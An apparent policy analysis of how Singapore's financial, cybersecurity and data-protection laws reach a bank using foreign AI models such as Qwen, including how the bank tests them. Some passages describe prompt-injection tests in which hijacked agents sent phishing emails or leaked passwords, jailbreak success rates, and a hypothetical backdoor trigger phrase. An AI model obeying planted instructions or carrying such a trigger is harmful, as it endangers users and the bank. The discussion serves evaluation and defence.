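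The nearest precedent concerns DBS, whose digital services failed repeatedly in 2023. That November, MAS barred the bank for six months from making non-essential changes to its computer systems, acquiring new businesses, or shrinking its network of branches and cash machines. The ban would presumably have delayed a new AI drafting tool. MAS had already required DBS to multiply the amount it set aside for operational risk by 1.8, which brought the extra capital it had to hold to about S$1.6 billion in total. If MAS can freeze most of the technology projects at Singapore's largest bank, it can surely stop a bank from using a particular model.

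But DBS had already failed its customers several times, and MAS could point to those failures. The reason for an order matters because a court can review whether an agency has used a power for its proper purpose. MAS could easily defend an order to drop Qwen on the ground that its drafts harm borrowers. An order to drop Qwen only because Alibaba is Chinese would be more open to challenge if MAS didn't explain how this endangers the bank or its customers. The bank might still lose, since Singapore's courts are reluctant to second-guess regulators on technical judgements and even more reluctant on national security. The bank would also have to be willing to sue the regulator that licenses it.

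MAS's existing technology Notices do not require a bank to establish where a model came from or how its developer trained it. The Notice on technology risk mainly covers systems whose failure would seriously disrupt the bank or its services. A bank must keep unplanned downtime for each such system to at most four hours in any twelve months, tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious incident, and report the cause within 14 days. A drafting assistant would rarely count as one of these critical systems, because loan officers can write agreements without it. The Notice also requires the bank to protect customer information, including whatever the loan officer types into Qwen.

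These rules deal well with a model that stops working or leaks data. They are less useful when the model keeps running but leaves out a clause, because the bank has had no outage or breach. MAS's outsourcing rules apply only when there is a supplier, though in that case they may be better suited to dealing with faulty work.

### Whether a bank outsources when it downloads a model

Section 47A of the Banking Act lets MAS impose binding requirements when a bank obtains services from someone else. MAS Notice 658, which took effect in December 2024, sets out the details. A bank must assess the provider, keep a register of its ongoing outsourced services and protect customer information. For the more important services, the contract must give the bank and MAS the right to audit the provider and obtain information from it.

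The audit right is valuable because it gives MAS, by contract, some of the access abroad that it lacks by law. A supplier can agree, as a condition of the bank's business, to admit MAS's inspectors to its offices in Virginia. If the supplier breaks that promise, MAS's remedy is still against the bank, which it can tell to find another supplier.

A subscription to a hosted model will often fall under these rules, because the supplier provides an ongoing service to the bank and may receive borrowers' details. The Banking Act separately forbids banks from disclosing customer information except in permitted circumstances, and the exception for outsourced work comes with conditions. A loan officer who pastes a borrower's file into a public chatbot could therefore put the bank in breach, whether the chatbot is DeepSeek's or OpenAI's.

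If the bank runs Qwen in a cloud company's Singapore data centre, the cloud company is the service provider. MAS's audit right then covers the machines, the logs and the staff who manage them, but not Qwen's developer, Alibaba, which has no contract with anyone in the arrangement.

A bank that downloads the weights of an Alibaba model and runs them on its own servers is probably not outsourcing, because nobody performs a service for it. Alibaba only published the weights, and the bank's own staff do the rest. If the bank paid a firm to maintain or retrain the model, the outsourcing rules would apply to that firm's work but not to Alibaba's.

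A vendor's product built on Qwen is an intermediate case. If the vendor runs the product for the bank, the bank is obtaining a service and the rules can apply. If the vendor only licenses the product for the bank to install itself, the arrangement is closer to a download. In either case, the audit right covers the vendor's records, which may show which base model the vendor chose and how it altered it.

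The most self-contained arrangement is therefore not covered by the binding rules on outsourcing. This is sensible with regard to borrowers' data, but MAS has to deal with any fault in the weights through its technology rules and its new Guidelines on AI.

Section 47A and Notice 658 do not apply to insurers, and MAS relies on guidelines for their outsourcing. If an insurer and a bank subscribed to the same foreign model, only the bank would have a binding duty under Notice 658 to secure audit rights.

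### The Guidelines of October 2026

The new Guidelines avoid much of this difficulty because they apply to the AI an institution uses, however the institution obtained it. MAS worked towards them for about two years. In December 2024 it published an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), on what it had observed in a review of banks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, MAS consulted on a draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, published an industry toolkit on 20 March and issued the final Guidelines on 7 October.

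The Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Xinhua and Tan reported that MAS grouped its main expectations under four headings. Boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks, with clear accountability for them. Institutions should identify, assess and manage the risks throughout the life of a system. They should also manage the risks of third-party AI. All of these measures should be in proportion to the risk.

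Tan reported that institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the earlier date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the later one to controls over the AI life cycle and the institution's capabilities. A bank should therefore know which AI it has, and who is responsible for it, a year before MAS expects it to have the full set of controls.

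This timetable is more generous than the draft's. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) described a proposed 12-month transition. The final version keeps this period for sections 3 and 4 and doubles it for the more laborious part. The extra year is probably reasonable for a bank that has to test dozens of applications, but AI models change quickly. DeepSeek released R1 less than two years ago, and by October 2028 banks are likely to be using models that do not yet exist.

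The Notices on technology risk and outsourcing already apply to banks that use Qwen, and MAS can already inspect the loan bank or give it a direction. Until October 2027, however, a bank can say that MAS's detailed expectations for AI have not yet taken effect.

Most published legal commentary on the Guidelines dates from before October 2026 and describes the draft, so its paragraph numbers refer to the draft, not the final text. The draft asked institutions to identify where they used AI, keep an inventory of it and assess how material each use was. Rahmat Lim explains that the assessment was based on the AI's impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. The result determined how much the institution was expected to do. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes a range from basic AI policies to controls over the full life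 cycle.

The draft added expectations for third-party AI that are important for foreign models. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, institutions should test such AI with their own data, carry out compensatory testing, consider whether they depend too heavily on particular suppliers, make contingency plans and seek audit rights. MAS's outsourcing expectations would also apply to third-party AI. Baker McKenzie's note *Singapore* adds that these controls should match the materiality of the risk.

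Compensatory testing means tests that a deployer runs because the supplier disclosed too little about the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* notes that the December 2024 review had already linked third-party AI to the need for such tests. The information paper recorded what MAS saw at banks, and the draft Guidelines then set out the practice as something MAS would expect of institutions generally. The duty is supervisory, so a bank that skips the tests commits no offence but will have trouble justifying the omission to an inspector.

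Neither the four main expectations nor the three factors in the draft's materiality assessment include a model's country of origin, so a bank following this process would ask the same questions about Qwen, Google's Gemma and SEA-LION. MAS comes closest to a test of nationality in its approach to outsourcing abroad, where it has long expected institutions to consider the political and legal conditions in the country where a provider operates. This expectation depends on where the service takes place, so it would apply to a subscription to a model hosted in Hangzhou but not to a copy of the same model in the bank's own data centre.

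This neutrality fits a regulator whose banks use technology from many countries. It also means that a bank could do everything MAS asks without considering whether a government had influenced the model's training. A careful bank would consider this without being prompted, as one of the ways a third party's model might behave badly.

### A Chinese model in the approval process

Suppose the bank runs Qwen3-32B on its own servers and wants approval for its loan-drafting tool under the new Guidelines. The bank's own managers would give that approval. MAS does not license models, and the bank does not need a certificate before using one.

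The process starts with an inventory entry. A useful entry would record the model's exact version, download source, licence, purpose and responsible manager, as well as the data it receives and any changes the bank has made to it. The bank can also store a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If a borrower complains two years later, the bank can use it to prove which model wrote the agreement.

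An entry that gives only "contract assistant" and the name of a software vendor would not show that the tool uses a foreign model. A bank that buys the tool therefore has to ask the vendor which model it uses. The bank can use the contract to require the vendor to answer and to announce any replacement of the model.

Next the bank assesses the tool's materiality. The impact is considerable because a loan agreement determines what a borrower owes, and a missing clause may cost the borrower money. The complexity is high because the model has about 32 billion parameters and nobody can trace a sentence in a draft back through them. Reliance is harder to judge. It would be low if loan officers read and corrected every draft, as they are supposed to, but the auditors found that the clause had been missing for months. This suggests that the officers had come to trust the drafts and were no longer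 reading them closely, so an accurate assessment would rate the tool as more material than its description implies.

The same model could get a lower rating for a different task. OCBC reportedly used Qwen to write computer code in 2025. A bank can test code automatically before using it, and its engineers can reverse a bad change. The assessment applies to a particular use of the model, so approval for one task should not carry over to another.

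The bank then looks at what the developer has disclosed. Alibaba has published the weights, a licence and a technical description of Qwen3, which is more than many sellers of closed models provide. But Alibaba had no reason to check whether the model drafts a Singapore loan agreement correctly in Malay, so the bank has to run its own tests.

The bank could test Qwen on past loans for which its lawyers have already settled the correct agreement, giving the model the facts of each loan and checking the draft for every clause that should be there. Digital Policy Alert lists the methods in MAS's 2024 review, and most of them apply here. In a sensitivity analysis, the bank would change one detail, such as the repayment date, and check that only the relevant parts of the draft change. An assessment of sub-populations would compare results by language or type of borrower, and might show that the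 clause is missing mostly from Malay drafts. In an adversarial simulation, a tester would hide an instruction to alter the interest rate in the borrower's own documents and check whether the model follows it.

The bank should set the pass mark before it sees the results. If it waits, its managers will be tempted to accept whatever score Qwen achieved, particularly when the tool has already saved the loan officers time.

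If Qwen leaves out the clause too often, the bank can refuse to approve it. A simpler solution may be to have ordinary software insert every compulsory clause from a template the lawyers have approved, and have Qwen write only the parts that vary from loan to loan. The bank could then approve the tool on the condition that the software confirms all the clauses are present before any draft goes out. This would solve the problem for borrowers even if nobody discovers why Qwen omits the clause.

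Refusal makes more sense when the bank can't easily check for the fault. Software can easily find a missing clause, but both the software and a tired loan officer may miss a subtle change in meaning, such as a sentence that lets the bank raise the interest rate at its own discretion. If the tests show mistakes like this and the bank has no reliable way to catch them, it should use another model or go back to drafting by hand. Some dangerous behaviour may also be too rare to show up in any reasonable number of tests.

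An approved tool still needs a contingency plan. Alibaba can't switch off the bank's copy of Qwen, so the plan mainly covers what to do if someone finds a serious flaw or the bank is ordered to stop using the model. The bank could keep its old templates ready and test a second model in advance. OCBC has said that it changes models when it finds a better one, and a bank that can do this can also change models in an emergency. The second model should not be another derivative of Qwen, because it could have the same flaw.

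Finally, the bank keeps checking the drafts after approval and repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the way officers use the tool. It needs to make a new decision for each new version of Qwen, even if Alibaba calls it an improvement. Under the final timetable, MAS expects the systems for the inventory and the materiality assessment to be in place from October 2027. The bank has until October 2028 to put in place the controls over the rest of this process, including testing.

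### Objections to the draft

ASIFMA supported MAS's general aims but raised practical objections to the draft in January 2026. It asked MAS to concentrate on AI that institutions buy directly, raised the problem of suppliers changing models without notice, and questioned what "inadequate" disclosure would mean for an open model.

Unannounced changes are a serious problem for a bank that subscribes to a hosted model. The bank may spend weeks testing the loan tool, only for the supplier to update the model days after the bank approves it. The test results are then for a version the bank no longer uses. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, and a bank can ask for advance notice in its contract, but a large supplier may refuse to change its terms for one bank in Singapore.

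MAS could reasonably expect the bank to look for changes itself. The bank could send the supplier the same hundred invented loans every morning and investigate if the drafts began to differ more than usual. This would cost far less than repeating the full approval process every week and would catch a large change quickly, though it might miss one that affected only a few unusual loans. If even this uncertainty is too high for the task, the bank has a good reason to run an open-weight model itself, since a downloaded copy changes only when the bank replaces it.

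ASIFMA's question about disclosure is harder. Compensatory testing applies when a supplier has told the bank too little. Disclosure for Qwen could be considered always inadequate, because Alibaba has no obligation to answer the bank's questions and has not published all its training material. It could also be considered unusually good, because the bank has the entire model and can examine it as closely as it likes. The developer of a closed American model may answer a large customer's questions, but it typically keeps its training data secret too and does not share the weights.

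A workable standard would depend on what the bank needs to know for the task. The loan bank needs evidence that the drafts contain the right clauses in all the languages its officers use. It can do less testing if the supplier has good evidence of this, but if nobody has it, the bank must produce it, whether the model is open or closed. The amount of testing would then depend on what evidence was missing, and banks would not have to argue about whether a model's documentation was adequate in general.

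MAS does not seem to have narrowed the Guidelines as much as ASIFMA wanted. As CNA reported it, accountability for third-party AI is broad enough to include a model built into a vendor's product. But being accountable for the result does not require a bank to investigate every supplier equally, and MAS's emphasis on proportionality gives banks some discretion. A bank could reasonably examine the model in its loan-drafting software in detail and ask its translators only a few questions about the model they use.

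MAS seems right not to have limited the Guidelines to direct purchases. Otherwise, a bank could have reduced its duties by buying Qwen inside another company's product, even though it would then have known less about the model. Letting banks do less where little can go wrong is a better way to address ASIFMA's worry about workload.

### The MindForge toolkit and the 2026 taskforce

Smaller institutions may need help applying broad expectations day to day. MAS offers some through Project MindForge, in which it works with the industry on AI risk. Digital Policy Alert reports that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other members developed the toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the toolkit contains a handbook on implementing AI risk management, with case studies from the participating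 institutions. Four days after the toolkit's publication, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI, which control what goes into and comes out of a model.

The case studies may be the most useful part for a small insurer that has never written an AI inventory, because they show what a larger firm did. But firms that help write the guidance have an interest in describing their current practices as sufficient. Neither handbook is binding, and an institution that follows the toolkit should check it against the final Guidelines, because MAS released the toolkit while it was still reviewing responses to the draft.

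MAS and the same association also formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce in July 2026. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) reported its creation alongside MAS's plan to issue expectations on quantum computing later in the year. Tan describes the taskforce's purpose as strengthening the industry's collective resilience to the risks of frontier AI models. A bank that has never used a foreign model still faces these risks because an attacker can use one against it, and information about such attacks is more useful when banks share it. The taskforce cannot give orders, so MAS would still have to use a Notice or a direction to compel a bank to act on what the group learned.

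MAS intends to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether more guidance is needed for AI agents. At the loan bank, an agent might collect the borrower's details, write the agreement and send it without waiting for an officer to read it. The bank could then no longer cite human review as a reason for describing its reliance on Qwen as low, and agreements missing a clause could reach hundreds of borrowers before anyone checked them.

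## Which other Singapore laws reach a foreign model or its supplier?

Several other Singapore laws can reach a foreign model or its supplier, but only through something connected with the model's use. The Cybersecurity Act protects important computer systems, the Personal Data Protection Act protects information about individuals, online-safety laws cover harmful content, and the Securities and Futures Act regulates financial markets. If the loan bank's only problem is that Qwen leaves out a clause, none of these laws clearly empowers an official to stop the bank from using the model.

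### Critical computer systems

The Cybersecurity Act's strongest everyday powers apply to critical information infrastructure, meaning computer systems that an essential service needs in order to keep running and whose loss would have a debilitating effect on that service in Singapore. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, whose office is the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), decides which systems qualify. The list of essential services in Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) includes banking, with corporate lending and payments among the examples, but does not mention insurance.

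The loan-drafting tool would almost certainly not qualify, and it would rarely count as critical under MAS's Notice on technology risk either. A system that used Qwen to screen payments might qualify if payments could not go through without it. The Act does not require the Commissioner to publish a designation, so outsiders may not know which of a bank's systems the Act covers.

If the bank owns a designated system, the Commissioner can demand details of its design and configuration, and of other computers the bank controls that communicate with it. The bank must provide these details even if its contract with a supplier requires confidentiality. It must also assess the system's cybersecurity risks every year and have the system audited every two years. The Commissioner can also give binding directions to one owner or to a class of owners. This power seems wide enough to make every bank remove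 a particular model from its critical systems, if the Commissioner thinks this necessary for cybersecurity. Disobeying a direction carries a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

Since 31 October 2025, a 2024 amendment has extended the Act to critical systems that a bank uses but someone else owns, in Singapore or abroad. The Commissioner regulates these systems through the bank, which, once designated, must get a legally binding commitment from the owner to provide information on request, report important changes and maintain any cybersecurity standards the government has prescribed. If the owner refuses, the Commissioner can order the bank to stop using the system "directly or indirectly". WongPartnership's *Cybersecurity Regulations 2026* (2026) reports that detailed rules for these arrangements took effect on 13 July 2026.

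This is the closest thing in these laws to a power to exclude a foreign hosted model. It could apply to a model in Hangzhou or Virginia, or to one inside a vendor's product, and Singapore would not need to enforce an order abroad. But it applies only if the essential service depends on the supplier's system, and few banks would let a payment system depend on a chatbot subscription.

The amended Act treats whoever has exclusive control of a virtual computer (one simulated in software) as its owner, so a bank that rents one from a cloud company may count as the owner. If the bank runs Qwen on that computer and controls its security settings, the duties of ownership would fall on the bank, not the cloud company.

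CSA can also investigate threats and incidents on any computer, critical or not. In a serious case, its officers can enter premises, copy programs from an affected computer and tell the owner to stop using it. They could therefore take the bank's own copy of Qwen, which the AI Safety Institute could not do without consent. The Commissioner may appoint outside specialists to advise on an investigation, so a researcher from the institute could legally take part, subject to the Act's secrecy rules.

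But an incident under the Act involves someone acting "without lawful authority" in a way that endangers a computer's security. If a criminal altered the bank's copy of Qwen, CSA could investigate. If Qwen just writes poor drafts, no one has acted without lawful authority, so these powers do not apply.

The minister in charge of cybersecurity can also order any person or organisation to take the measures needed to counter a threat to computers, if there is a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or to national security. These measures can include obtaining information about how a program works, and anyone who disobeys faces up to ten years in prison. The minister could give such an order to Alibaba's Singapore unit, though the unit might have little information to hand over.

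The government's response to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, shows how little leverage these powers give over a developer abroad. In May 2026 MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government had no access to the model and could not test it. The ministry was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI laboratories. CSA wrote that day to the boards of all owners of critical systems, asking them to review their defences against attacks that use AI. It was also reviewing the owners' legal obligations. MDDI pointed to CSA's authority to direct and enforce action where necessary, but did not suggest that this authority could be used to make Anthropic provide the model.

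### Cloud companies and data centres

Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. Under it, IMDA will license large cloud companies and data centres. According to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a cloud company needs a licence if its infrastructure and platform services earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years. A data centre that serves other companies needs one if its computing equipment requires at least 10 megawatts of power.

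Licensees must manage security risks, prepare for disasters and report serious disruptions. IMDA will be able to fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*). The detailed requirements were still being worked out when the Bill passed.

This matters to banks because a failure at one data centre can affect many of their customers. MDDI cites a cooling failure in October 2023 that disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and led to 2.5 million failed payment and cash-machine transactions. The law will give IMDA real power over the companies that host models in Singapore, and the revenue test does not depend on their nationality. But the law regulates how reliably these companies provide computing, so a cloud company could comply while hosting a copy of Qwen that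 leaves the clause out of every loan agreement.

The law will have less effect on the other routes. The security licence does not cover data centres that a company uses only for its own purposes, such as a bank's own servers. A vendor that builds Qwen into contract software would not normally need a licence either, because it would be selling an application rather than infrastructure or a platform, though the cloud company hosting the software might need one.

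The 2024 amendments to the Cybersecurity Act include separate duties for major providers of digital infrastructure, including those that serve Singapore from abroad. Jacob, Poon and Choo (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity 2026* that these provisions were still pending after the other amendments took effect. Lee reported in October that the government would align the provisions' reporting requirements with those of the new law.

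### Borrowers' personal data

The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) applies when an organisation collects, uses or discloses information about an identifiable person. A loan officer who types a borrower's name and income into Qwen is using personal data. A corporate borrower's accounts are not personal data, though details of its directors and guarantors may be.

Under the Act, a bank may normally send personal data to another country, whether China or the United States, only if the recipient is legally bound to protect it to a standard comparable to the Act's. The bank can usually arrange this by contract. The rule makes it risky for a bank to use a consumer chatbot whose terms let the supplier keep whatever users type.

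The PDPA defines an organisation broadly enough to include a foreign company with no office in Singapore. If a supplier abroad processes borrowers' details only on the bank's instructions, most of the Act's duties stay with the bank. If the supplier also keeps the details to train its next model, it is using them for its own purposes and takes on the full duties. The Personal Data Protection Commission could then legally act against the supplier, but it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Singapore.

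The Commission can direct an organisation to stop collecting, using or disclosing personal data in breach of the Act and to destroy data it collected unlawfully, according to Singapore Statutes Online. Such a direction could effectively end the bank's use of a hosted model for loans to individuals. The Commission could also issue one if the bank had trained its copy of Qwen further on old loan files without a lawful basis. The Act's list of directions does not mention models trained on such data, but the list is not exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that the bank must delete the altered model too.

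The PDPA can apply to all four routes whenever the bank uses personal data, but it does little to regulate a model that handles the data lawfully and then writes a bad contract. The transfer rule does not apply if the data stays in Singapore. The bank may also fail to apply it to a model inside a vendor's product, because the bank may not know that the vendor sends borrowers' details to a supplier abroad.

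### Blocking an online service

Singapore can have internet providers block a website, but the main laws for doing so apply only to harmful content or crime, so they don't cover a missing clause in a loan agreement. Under the Broadcasting Act, IMDA can tell a social media service to remove access to material such as incitement to terrorism or the sexual exploitation of children, and can have the service blocked if it refuses. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets officials order internet providers to block a site, or app stores to remove an app, when they suspect that criminals are using it for scams or certain other offences.

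Indonesia and Malaysia had used this kind of power to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, when Cai Yinzhou asked MDDI in February 2026 whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI did not commit to requiring them. It said that testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as standards and safeguards matured. It also pointed to existing codes on online safety and to the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, a law to help victims of online harms that had not yet taken effect. The government was thus prepared to act against harmful material from an AI tool before it had settled how to test the tool.

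Even a lawful block would affect only some banks. It could cut off DeepSeek's own chatbot and any vendor's product that depended on DeepSeek's servers. It would not affect a bank that used a DeepSeek model through an American cloud company or one that had already downloaded the weights. The government could prevent some new downloads by blocking Hugging Face, but this would also cut off Google's Gemma and AI Singapore's own models.

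### Conduct abroad that affects Singapore's markets

Singapore's Acts generally apply only within the country unless they provide otherwise. CMS's *Financial services in Singapore* explains that section 339 of the Securities and Futures Act extends the Act's main offences to conduct partly in Singapore, and to conduct wholly abroad that has "a substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect in Singapore". The section is an example of the effects principle in international law.

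An unlicensed company in California could commit an offence by selling customers in Singapore an AI service that manages investment funds, even if it never opens an office in Singapore. In deciding whether the effect in Singapore is substantial and foreseeable, MAS considers how many people there received the offer, whether the company advertised to them or accepted their orders, and whether it set prices in Singapore dollars. It also considers any harm to the financial system or to investors' confidence.

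Section 339 applies only if the conduct abroad would be an offence under the Act, such as manipulating a market or providing certain investment services without a licence, so it does not create a general duty to make safe models. Drafting an ordinary loan agreement is not a regulated activity under the Act, so Alibaba would commit no such offence if Qwen left out the clause, whichever route the bank had used. Publishing weights for anyone to download also shows few of the signs MAS looks for.

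### Rules for the government's own staff

In March 2025 Gerald Giam, a member of parliament, asked whether the government was considering restrictions on public officers' use of DeepSeek, as some other countries had imposed. MDDI (2025) answered that the government had processes for evaluating technology for each use, based on factors such as performance, security and resilience. It did not announce a ban or say that officers were free to use DeepSeek. It also did not name country of origin as a factor, although a security assessment could take it into account.

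The government's rules on data are more specific. In January 2024, the Ministry of Communications and Information said that officials could adapt open-source models for work with sensitive data but had to run them on government servers and computers (MCI, 2024). For less sensitive data, agencies could use models that private companies owned and managed, under contracts that barred the companies from keeping the data and limited its use in training other models. In July 2026, the ministry, by then renamed MDDI, told Parliament that this overall approach still applied (MDDI, 2026). It said in another answer that officers may not enter sensitive or classified information into AI systems that the government has not approved.

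In April 2026 another member asked what would stop a foreign government from forcing a vendor based there to hand over citizens' data. MDDI (2026) replied that agencies limited vendors' access, expected safeguards such as encryption, and might require sensitive data to stay in a particular place. A contract cannot override a vendor's duties under its home country's law, but a vendor that never kept the data, or cannot decrypt it, has much less to hand over.

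The government makes these rules as an employer and as the body responsible for its own data, so they do not bind private banks. A ministry can tell its staff which chatbots to use, just as OCBC can tell its own. To impose the same rule on OCBC, the government would need a power over banks granted by Parliament. A bank that handled data for a ministry might have to accept similar terms, but only under its contract. The PDPA, by contrast, binds private organisations and generally leaves public agencies to separate rules.

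### A downloaded model with no supplier

Suppose the bank downloads Qwen, runs it on a server with no internet connection and pays nobody to maintain it. The PDPA still governs how the bank uses borrowers' details, but no data goes abroad or to a supplier. There is no online service to block, and no host to license under the new infrastructure law. The Cybersecurity Act's rules for critical systems would apply only if the bank connected the server to one. CSA could then ask about the server and, if it threatened the critical system's security, have the bank disconnect it.

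A deliberately planted fault would be harder to classify. If someone had trained the model to help an intruder enter the bank's network when it read a certain phrase, CSA would have a strong case for treating this as a cybersecurity threat. CSA's authority would be much less clear if the phrase only made the model draft loans on better terms for one company, because the bank's computers might still be secure in the ordinary sense and the bank had chosen to run the model.

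MAS could still order the bank to stop using the model in either case, because its powers over the bank do not depend on a data transfer, a supplier or a cyberattack. But MAS would first have to learn of the fault, and an offline model sends no traffic for an outsider to monitor.

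## What can testing show about a foreign model?

Testing can show how often a model makes a particular mistake on the kinds of input tested. It can't show that the model has no other faults, and it rarely shows where a fault came from. A few hundred trial drafts would probably reveal that Qwen often drops the early-repayment clause, but probably not a fault that appears only when a borrower's file contains a certain phrase.

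### Queries, weights and training records

A tester with query access can send text to a hosted model and read the reply, which is enough to count mistakes, compare replies across languages and try to make the model misbehave. But the reply comes from the supplier's whole service, which may add hidden instructions and filters to the model, and the tester usually can't separate their effects. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and warned that some of its refusal figures partly measured the provider's behaviour. Some of the group's other results changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. The supplier can also watch the tests.

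A tester with the weights works on a fixed copy, with no filters except those the tester adds. The tester can also retrain the copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and study its internal activity as it runs. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI, the American institute, ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself in 2025. The political censorship it found therefore appears to be part of the model, since no filter in Hangzhou could have affected the replies. But researchers can only sometimes link a behaviour to activity inside a model, so a tester with only the weights may not be able to explain why Qwen omits a clause.

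The training data and the developer's records would make the cause much easier to find. Alibaba's engineers could search the training text for loan agreements that lack the clause, or check whether the training had rewarded shorter drafts. They could also test earlier versions to find out when the fault appeared. These checks might still fail, because 36 trillion tokens are too many to read and records can be incomplete, but outsiders can't attempt them without the data and records. Developers who publish weights seldom publish this material. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* points out that the supplementary material for DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 counted the mathematics problems used in training but did not say where the data came from.

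An institute in Singapore can therefore examine Qwen or DeepSeek more closely than GPT or Claude, whose developers do not release the weights. CAISI is in a similar position. For its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it had to query OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. Unlike an ordinary customer, it measured the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off. Singapore's institute has not announced a similar arrangement.

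Weights are less useful to a tester who lacks the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as Qwen3-32B, and few banks or universities have enough processors for a model of that size.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has produced much of the detailed government evidence on Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counted five reports on them from January 2025 to August 2026.

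In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built agents on the models, gave them tasks in a simulated workplace, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on frontier American models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared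 with 8% for the American models.

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, was the most hostile response and called the report a political hit piece. Hartford objected that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else could check, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and found no evidence of a backdoor or of data leaving the user's computer. The last point is correct and important for a bank. CAISI showed that outsiders could easily misuse DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek had planted something in them. The complaint about open models is only partly fair, because CAISI did test one, gpt-oss, but testing more would have helped to show whether the weakness was specific to Chinese models or common among open models. The politics were visible when the American commerce secretary announced the results, saying that they showed why "relying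 on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Private benchmarks are justified because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked roughly level with leading American models. On CAISI's full set, which included private tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, a model then eight months old.

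CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

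Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticised the calculation because three of the nine benchmarks accounted for the large gap, and CAISI had run one of those three only in part for V4 and estimated the rest. CAISI also tested programming with a simple set-up instead of the specialised tools that developers train their models to use. Brand and Lambert cited another index from the research group Epoch AI that put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to embarrass DeepSeek, but a different reasonable choice would have given a different number of months.

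The scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which it completed in July, show how much depends on the task. All are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
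| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The models score nearly the same on examination questions but very differently on PortBench. Neither result would help the loan bank much, because drafting a contract is unlike either task.

GLM-5.2 also differed from DeepSeek's earlier models on security. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, so a bank that rejected it because DeepSeek R1 was easy to hijack would be relying on the wrong evidence. However, attacks that CAISI's software tailored to GLM-5.2 succeeded sooner than they did on closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without any stated bad purpose.

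In these safeguard tests, the American models had their suppliers' outer filters on, as they would for a customer, while CAISI ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a company might on its own servers. The comparison fairly reflects what each buyer gets initially. But a bank can add filters to a downloaded model, and CAISI did not measure how much of the gap they would close.

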